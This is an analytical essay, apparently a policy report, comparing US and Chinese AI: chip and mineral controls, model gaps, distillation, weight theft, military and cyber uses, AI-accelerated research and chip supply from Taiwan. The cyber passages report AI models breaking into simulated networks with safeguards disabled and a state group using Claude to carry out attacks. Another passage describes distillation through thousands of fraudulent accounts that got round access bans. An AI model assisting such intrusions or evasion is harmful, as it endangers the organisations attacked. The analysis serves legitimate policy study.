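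The first January date is also when the broader trade truce expires. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the minerals extension a sign of "goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). In Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stressed that China had kept its licensing system and could bring back the ban. The extension came five days after the American rule on renting chips took effect. Washington had tightened its controls despite the threat of losing minerals. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the latest American restrictions, according to China Money Network, but Beijing did not end the truce.

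### Which kind of leverage lasts longer

Mineral controls do damage faster than chip controls. Many factories keep small stocks, and a car cannot leave the plant without a magnet that costs a few dollars, so shortages do damage within weeks. Chip controls work slowly because Chinese companies can keep using the chips they already own.

The minerals are easier to replace. Many countries have deposits but lack refineries and magnet plants. Adding gallium recovery to an existing aluminium-ore refinery might take two or three years, and developing a new supply of the scarcest rare earths, such as dysprosium, perhaps five to ten. By comparison, China is probably several years from making enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and about a decade from making extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Replacing the minerals still requires steady government support, because China can lower its prices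 and bankrupt new producers. Japan began looking for other suppliers after China restricted rare-earth shipments during a dispute in 2010, and more than a decade later it still bought over half its rare earths from China.

The harm from losing Chinese minerals depends on the mineral. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 per cent. Buyers can also get around a ban by importing through other countries. After the 2024 ban, American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico rose sharply, and much of it probably came from China. Rare-earth magnets matter far more because so many large industries need them. A long cutoff would hurt carmakers and weapons manufacturers most. AI companies would suffer less directly, through shortages of hard drives, cooling fans and parts for chipmaking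 machines.

China's control over minerals is therefore most useful for winning quick concessions, while American control over chipmaking equipment and memory can hold China back for longer. The United States is already trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals. The shortages of 2025 led the Defense Department to buy a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth producer, and guarantee it a minimum price for ten years.

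## Who controls frontier models, and how quickly others catch up

Private companies control the best AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest ones on sale and decide who may use them. Chinese developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are a few months behind and publish many of their best models for anyone to download.

A lead in models is harder to hold than a lead in chips. To match TSMC, a competitor needs machines that only one company sells and years of practice using them. A competitor can match a model by copying the model file, training on the model's answers or working out how the developer made it. Developers also can't earn money from a model without letting customers use it, which gives competitors a chance to study it.

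### The gap in months

Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models measure how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, combines public tests with private ones that developers have never seen. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), estimate the gap in hacking ability.

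| Source | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability since 2023 | Best at each date | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | About 8 |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 6 |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro (December 2026) | About 3 |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| UK AISI, hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | About 4 |

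The estimates differ partly because analysts measure the lag in different ways. Scores rise in jumps as new models come out, so a Chinese score usually falls between two American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, an analyst who writes as scaling01 explains that measuring from the American model just above gives a different lag from measuring from the one just below. Raschka measures from the first model that equalled or beat the Chinese score, which gives the shorter lag. The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, only because Moonshot had released nothing better since.

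Percentages make the gap look smaller. Stanford HAI put the top American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Such figures depend heavily on the scale. On Arena.ai, users compare two models' work without knowing which model did which, and the site turns their votes into ratings. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had a web-development rating of 1,565 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 had 1,534, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* (2026). The standard formula for such ratings is:

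chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Users would therefore prefer Opus about 54 per cent of the time. If Arena.ai added 1,000 points to every rating, that chance would stay the same, but the gap between the two models' ratings would shrink from 2 per cent to about 1 per cent.

### Coding and hacking results

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October 2026, is at or near the frontier in much practical programming. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, gives these scores, which Moonshot compiled from its own tests and other published results:

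| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long programming projects (SWE-Marathon) | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 |
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 |

Artificial Analysis ran the second test itself and gave Kimi 67 per cent. Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released three months earlier, scored 13 per cent. The scientific results show that the newer model's performance is uneven.

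Public tests can overstate a model's ability because developers know what is in them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared results on a public programming test with those on its own private one, in which models rewrite a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent on the public test, against 81 per cent for GPT-5.5, but 42 per cent on the private test, against 78 per cent. The private test may also be harder, which could widen the gap between models.

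Hacking tests show a similar pattern. Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new networks as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. In July, UK AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, which it thinks has broadly held.

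### Unreleased models

Public comparisons can understate the American lead because laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. Raschka's figures count only publicly available models, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a public gap of three months means an actual gap of six. Chinese laboratories may also hold models back, but they have less compute for training models that they don't release.

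Some models are available only to selected users. One of these, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 80 per cent on CAISI's private programming test, compared with 61 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy.

### Published methods and falling costs

Knowing that a method works helps competitors even when its details are secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept the training method secret. DeepSeek developed its own method, matched o1-preview 130 days later with DeepSeek-R1, and published both the method and the weights. Other developers could then build on both. Moonshot based the design of its Kimi K2 on an earlier DeepSeek model.

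Reaching a given level of ability also gets cheaper. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute required halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The same chips therefore achieve about 2.8 times as much each year. If a developer's compute also grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with world chip sales, its effective compute grows about sevenfold. A follower with the same methods reaches the leader's current level after:

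lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, which would put the Chinese laboratory nearly eight months behind. The national ratio of about seven to one would imply a lag of a year. Doubling the American advantage would add only about four months because the follower's effective compute grows so quickly.

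The calculation is crude because it assumes both sides learn of better methods at the same time, but its result of eight months is close to several of the measured gaps. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month gap is much shorter than expected from compute alone. Moonshot may have better methods, it may have learned from American models, or its model may do better on tests than in real work.

### Distillation

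To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model on the answers. Each answer is a worked example that would otherwise cost money to produce. The technique helps most with post-training, in which a model already trained on a vast amount of text learns to follow instructions and carry out tasks. It does much less to replace that initial training, which uses huge amounts of compute. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the model as "somewhat distilled". His best guess was that it was six months behind overall, but closer in post-training.

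In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of putting 16 million exchanges through Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI told members of Congress the same month that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models and was using new methods to hide it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI can see this traffic, but both also have a commercial interest in restricting their competitors.

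CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls the practice a campaign to extract American capabilities and links it to China's shortage of compute. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from Fudan University in China, disputes this, calling distillation a "widely accepted industry technique" and objecting to treating it as theft or a security threat. Both sides have a point. Developers everywhere distil their own large models into smaller ones, and American companies trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission. But opening thousands of accounts under false names breaks Anthropic's terms of service.

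Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation. Brookings, cited by Just Security, observes that it may partly explain how Chinese laboratories get so close to American ones with far less compute. American efforts to stop distillation offer a test of how much it matters. The White House issued a memorandum in April, both houses of Congress have worked on bills, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate their defences. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that this crackdown and export controls together could increase the Chinese lag to as much as nine months. If the lag does not grow, distillation probably mattered less than the American companies believe.

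### Theft of weights

A thief who copied a model's weights would get the whole model at once. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fit on an ordinary hard drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transmit them in about six hours. Developers can defend themselves by limiting how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights and how many employees have access to the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. It concludes that companies could not resist the most capable states without government help.

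There is no well-documented public case of a state stealing a frontier model, although a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep it secret. Theft of other AI secrets is better documented. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about Google's AI chips and data-centre software to benefit Chinese companies.

Stealing a model's weights would close the gap only until the victim built its next model. The thief would still need chips to run the stolen model and would not automatically learn how to train a successor.

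### Keeping models from rivals

American companies began shutting out Chinese customers before the government told them to. OpenAI blocked developers in China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic went further and refused companies anywhere in the world that were more than half owned by Chinese companies. Anthropic's ban stops large firms from openly building products on Claude, but the 24,000 fraudulent accounts it reported suggest that the ban does much less to stop people willing to lie.

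Companies also restrict models that are unusually good at hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair flaws in widely used software before attackers had similar tools. The head start was short, because Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights about five months after Mythos 5 appeared, and no company can recall weights once people have downloaded them. UK AISI found that Kimi refused none of the hacking tasks it was given. Each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). The tests used simulated networks, and neither model completed the hardest one.

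Defenders were already struggling to fix a surge of software flaws disclosed in October, according to *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026).

The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had found weaknesses and told the government about them. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models, but they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If Chinese models remain less than a year behind, secrecy may give engineers less than a year to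 replace the vulnerable systems.

### Open weights as foreign policy

Publishing weights suits a country that is short of chips. Moonshot could not serve the whole world from its own data centres, but users who download Kimi supply the compute themselves. *Two Loops* (2026), a report for the US Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, contrasts the American laboratories' bet on compute with a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers.

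Price is a large part of the appeal. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Users can also adapt an open-weight model and keep their data on their own machines. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3's licence lets users run, modify and redistribute the model, although large companies that sell access need a separate agreement. A government that worries about losing access to American models may value this independence more than a few months of extra capability.

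China's open models give it influence, but less control than a chokepoint would, because Beijing cannot switch off a model that runs on a Brazilian company's servers. Users who build on Kimi have a reason to choose the next version, and many will never change how it answers political questions. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did.

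The United States was slow to respond with open-weight models of its own. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for them in July 2025, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b the following month. It scored about 140 on Epoch AI's index, while a model that Alibaba had released eleven days earlier scored 145. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent. Raschka places Ergo about six months behind the best closed model and three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The United States could close that gap by publishing a stronger model, but Chinese developers could download it too.

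### What compute adds when models are equal

A lead in publicly available models currently lasts about three to eight months, plus however long the leader has used its next model in private. Each month of lead may matter more than it used to. Mowshowitz observed that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but that "the months are denser now" because capabilities improve faster. AI that speeds up AI research would strengthen this effect.

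If two countries had identical models, the one with more compute could still do more with them. Just storing Kimi K3's parameters at one byte each takes ten of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 35 H100s, and serving many users takes far more. With seven times as much compute, the United States could run roughly seven times as many copies as China, or let each copy work much longer on a hard problem. It could also run more experiments to develop the next model. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic, which supports tighter export controls, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. Chinese executives seem to agree. David Feith notes that DeepSeek's founder and leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have publicly called limited access to advanced chips their main constraint.

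Once one copy of an AI model has solved a problem, running more copies adds little. China could therefore match the United States in a few priority areas while having much less AI for everything else.

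## How compute turns into military and economic power

Some uses of AI, such as guiding drones, need only a few chips, while others, such as AI research, can use as many as a country has. A large compute lead therefore matters far more in research than in guiding drones. Every use also depends on more than chips, such as factories, trained soldiers or companies willing to reorganise their work.

### Cyber operations

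Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and that one run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

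The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Real systems are harder to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

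At $168 each, attacks on a thousand similar networks would cost about $168,000, so a shortage of compute would not stop even a small state. Compute matters more in the search for unknown flaws in well-protected software, where most attempts fail. If the attempts are independent:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of breaking a target on each attempt, 100 attempts give it a 63 per cent chance of success and 700 attempts give it a 99.9 per cent chance. A sevenfold compute lead is therefore a large advantage against such a target, but it does not help against one that the model has no chance of breaking.

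Defenders can use compute the same way to find their own flaws first, but they then have to repair machines that hospitals or power companies cannot easily switch off. *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

A successful hack does not win a war by itself. An hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some the Ukrainian army relied on. Ukraine switched to other links, and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

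An attacker may not need its own chips. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. China denies sponsoring such groups.

### Intelligence and targeting

Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read or listen to. AI can sort through it, sometimes with modest amounts of compute. If an agency recorded a million three-minute phone calls an hour, and one chip could transcribe speech 100 times faster than people talk, the agency would need about 500 chips to keep up. It would need many more if a frontier model had to compare each call with everything else the agency knew.

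Armies use similar software to choose targets. The US military's Maven Smart System puts satellite images, drone video and other reports on one screen and suggests possible targets. Emelia Probasco found in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an American army corps using Maven could do its targeting work with about 20 people, compared with about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 20-person figure comes from exercises, in which no enemy was jamming the corps's communications or shelling its headquarters.

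Israel used AI on a large scale in Gaza. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking each one before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputes this and says Lavender is a database that helps analysts. Faster targeting may have led to more strikes, and so more mistakes, but Israel still fought for two years before the ceasefire of October 2025.

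Israel ran some of this work on rented computers, and an army that rents compute from abroad can lose part of it during a war. The Associated Press found that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI rose almost 200-fold after the attacks of October 2023. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after reports that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on the company's servers.

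### Drones and other autonomous weapons

Human pilots steer most military drones in Ukraine by video over a radio link. Jamming often breaks the link in the last few hundred metres. Both sides have therefore added software that visually tracks a target once the pilot has chosen it, so the drone can finish the attack alone. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

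Drone tracking software needs little compute. Ukrainian intelligence found a small Nvidia Jetson computer in one Russian drone, despite the export controls. The module has roughly a fortieth of an H100's rated performance. A million drones carrying one each would therefore need the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s, less than a third of the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. Training the software also takes little compute compared with training a frontier model, and it can be trained on combat video.

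Drone warfare depends more on mass production than on compute. Ukraine made well over a million drones in 2024, many of them with Chinese motors, batteries and cameras. The United States has far more compute than any other country. In 2023 it launched the Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons by August 2025, mainly to deter China, but the programme had reportedly delivered only hundreds by then.

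More ambitious weapons could need more compute. Commanders might want thousands of drones to coordinate and adapt to an enemy's tactics, and developers could train them to do this in millions of simulated battles. No recent war has tested such a force at scale.

### Economic output

Economic strength pays for armies and sustains them in a long war. Compute adds to output when AI does work that people would otherwise do, such as writing software or handling insurance claims. If the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, and people move to the jobs that AI cannot do, then:

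new output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ (share of work AI cannot do + share it can do ÷ speed-up)

If AI made half of all work ten times faster, it would multiply output by 1.8. A country with seven times as much compute might do the same half 70 times faster, but this would multiply its output by only 1.97, leaving it about 8 per cent ahead of the first country. Making 70 per cent of the work ten times faster would multiply output by 2.7. In this example, finding more uses for AI raises output more than adding compute to existing uses. The calculation is pessimistic because people buy more of whatever becomes cheap, but it shows how work that AI cannot do limits the gain.

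### How AI could speed up its own development

AI research needs a lot of compute. Researchers use chips to test ideas, successful ideas lead to better models, and those models help design and program the next tests. A developer with more chips can repeat this cycle faster, so a lead in compute could grow into a much larger lead in AI.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the cycle of AI improving AI into three steps. Better AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The second step is weak if researchers must wait for chips to test their ideas, and the third is weak if good ideas become harder to find. With a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps accelerating only if the three steps together are strong enough to overcome these limits.

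A simple formula shows what a compute lead could be worth:

ratio of research speeds = (ratio of compute)^exponent

If research speed rises with the square root of compute (an exponent of 0.5), a country with seven times as much compute does research about 2.6 times as fast. The table also shows a ratio of 3.5, Parrack's estimate for leading American and Chinese laboratories. The last column assumes the sevenfold lead and gives the leader's gain in months of work at the follower's speed.

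| Exponent | Speed with 7 times the compute | Speed with 3.5 times the compute | Lead gained in a year (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 8 |
| 0.45 | 2.4 times | 1.8 times | 17 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 times | 1.9 times | 20 |
| 0.75 | 4.3 times | 2.6 times | 40 |
| 1 | 7 times | 3.5 times | 72 |

Nobody has measured the exponent well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

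research speed ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

This gives an exponent of 0.45 when two laboratories have equally productive staff. But if AI does the research, compute supplies the labour too. A laboratory with seven times the compute then also has seven times the labour, and the exponent rises to 1. The true figure would probably be lower, because many copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas.

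Data from AI developers do not yet show how well labour can replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) studied spending at four developers. One version of their analysis suggested that researchers could easily make up for missing chips, but a version that accounted for the rising cost of experiments on the largest models suggested that they could hardly do so at all.

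Recent evidence suggests that compute alone does not give a large advantage. With an exponent of 0.5 and 3.5 times the compute, American laboratories would gain about ten months on Chinese ones each year, but the measured gap has averaged seven months since 2023 and has not grown at close to that rate. The exponent may be below 0.5, or Chinese developers may make up most of the difference through published methods and distillation.

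### Evidence that AI is speeding up research

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analysed the tests, and was 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

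METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check it. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli argues that AI explains less than half of the acceleration in research. If AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong reason to buy them more chips, which also speed up the work. In Greenblatt's model, research speed roughly doubles if labour quadruples with no extra compute, or if labour and compute both double, so a doubling of speed could have either cause. If Tadepalli is right, chips remain essential to fast progress, and export controls would slow a rival's research even after AI had automated much of the labour.

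Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's research its own models do. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. It did none of the work fully autonomously, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an account of the method by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and another copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. The steep rise is probably real, but the ratings are not independent because Anthropic used its own model to assess that model's contribution.

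METR also measures the length of tasks that a model completes with 50% success, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. The length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models, on newer tasks with answers that software can check.

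Models do worse at work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

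Tests may also exaggerate what models do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's measurements with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time was 33 times the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times the real figure at Google. A laboratory could still gain a lot from AI that handles only short tasks if it can run thousands of those tasks at once.

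Some observers expect the acceleration to compound. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that simply extending the trend would produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck likely to stop the trend, though Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. Davidson, who is more cautious, thinks METR's findings rule out the strongest claims that a lack of chips blocks progress, but that chips could still become the limit later. If they did, the United States would have an advantage because it has most of the chips.

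### Ding's theory of adoption

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, matter most to the balance of power. These take decades to spread, and the country that uses them in the most industries gains the most. Ding doubts that being the first to invent a technology decides which powers rise. He contrasts his view with an older account, in which a country becomes stronger than its rivals by dominating a few new industries and earning large profits from them.

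He supports the theory with three cases:

| Period | What the older account stresses | What Ding stresses |
|---|---|---|
| About 1780–1840 | Britain's lead in cotton textiles | Britain's many mechanics, who spread iron machinery through the economy |
| About 1870–1914 | Germany's lead in chemicals | America's mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and interchangeable parts |
| About 1960–2000 | Japan's lead in consumer electronics and memory chips | America's wide supply of software engineers, who spread computers |

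The second and third cases are the most useful for judging the theories. Germany and Japan led some of the most advanced industries of their time, but neither overtook the United States. Ding attributes this to American universities and professional bodies, which trained many ordinary engineers who could adapt the new technology to thousands of businesses. France had excellent scientists during the first industrial revolution, but too few people with the practical skills to use their discoveries.

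Electricity shows why adoption can take so long. The economic historian Paul David described how factories at first replaced one steam engine with one large electric motor and changed little else. The big gains came after owners put a small motor on each machine and rearranged their buildings around the flow of work. Electric motors provided about 5 per cent of US factory power in 1899 and did not provide more than half until around 1920.

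Three cases are a small sample, and other causes are hard to rule out. The United States, for example, had a larger population than Germany and more coal and oil. Ding's theory explains slow changes in economic strength better than sudden changes in military strength, because an army can adopt a weapon without waiting for the rest of the economy.

### Institutional limits

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar argument to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. Both changed societies profoundly but gradually. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving fast, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI could find promising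 drugs quickly, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found safe ways to shorten them.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to automating its own development. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers. The researchers plan to repeat these tests as models improve, which should show whether the gap is growing.

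The same reasoning applies to armies, which have slow purchasing processes, old equipment and officers trained in other methods. But war can loosen these limits. Ukrainian units buy drones directly from manufacturers and change the drones' software within weeks. A country at peace may leave much of its AI advantage unused, then adopt AI quickly once fighting starts, provided it still has time and working factories.

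### The case for a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. People who expect AI to provide one think history is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. Electricity spread slowly because people had to redesign factories and learn new trades. Capable AI could speed up its own adoption by planning the redesign, writing the software and training the staff.

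They also expect a short lead to become much more valuable. If AI made research ten times faster, a laboratory six months ahead would be five years of work ahead at the old pace. A government could use that lead in a few military projects, such as disabling an enemy's communications or designing new sensors, without first transforming its whole economy. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares this advantage with that of the American-led coalition in the Gulf War of 1991, which had far better technology than Iraq and destroyed much of its army while losing only a few hundred soldiers.

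The military scholar Stephen Biddle argued instead that advanced weapons produced such lopsided results in that war only because Iraqi troops also made basic mistakes, such as hiding their positions poorly and posting too few guards. A better-trained army might have lost too, but only after inflicting much heavier losses on the coalition.

The early nuclear age also shows that a technical monopoly may not bring control. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet it could not stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments in eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. American leaders had few bombs at first and were unwilling to use them to prevent these moves. Today China has hundreds of nuclear warheads, some of them on submarines. To remove that threat, the United States would have to find the submarines and destroy or intercept nearly every missile, which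 would require large numbers of sensors and weapons as well as advanced software. A cyberattack on Chinese command systems might be quicker, but planners could not fully test it beforehand.

### What each view implies for China

China makes nearly 30 per cent of the world's manufactured goods by value, well ahead of the United States. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. In August 2025 the Chinese government launched its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI agents and devices to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

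If adoption decides which powers rise, China could gain more from using good open-weight models in its factories than the United States gains from using slightly better models in its offices. Ding is less sure that China will succeed. In a 2023 article on China's "diffusion deficit", he found that China ranked much higher for innovation than for spreading new technology through its economy. Its best companies were impressive, but many ordinary firms had been slow to adopt tools such as cloud computing. His data predate the AI boom, but government targets are not evidence that companies use AI well. The outcome is also uncertain under Kapoor and colleagues' argument, because it depends on which country reforms its institutions faster.

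Those who expect a decisive advantage think China's factories will matter less if American AI starts improving itself first, because a country several years ahead in weapons design or hacking might not need to match Chinese production. But new designs still have to be manufactured, and AI that could run factories with few workers would be especially valuable to a country that already had the factories and robots. The United States would then have to keep its lead long enough to build more factories and robots of its own.

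If feedback in AI research is strong, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen, perhaps first in models that companies have not released. Released models showed no such widening by December 2026. If Ding is right, the better measure is how many ordinary manufacturers, hospitals and army units use AI well, but neither country publishes reliable figures on this.

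## What the world would lose if Taiwan's chip plants stopped

The American lead in compute depends on a steady supply of new chips, and most of them still come from Taiwan. Four kinds of event could stop that supply, and they differ mainly in how long the plants would take to recover. The recovery times below are rough judgements, since no chip industry of this size has ever shut down.

| Event | What would stop production | Time to recover afterwards |
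|---|---|---|
| Quarantine or blockade | Lack of fuel, chemicals and parts | Weeks to months |
| Damage in war | Broken machines, missing staff | Years |
| Deliberate disabling | Locked or wrecked machines | Weeks if locked, years if wrecked |
| Capture | Loss of foreign parts, servicing and software | Perhaps never at the leading edge |

### Quarantine and blockade

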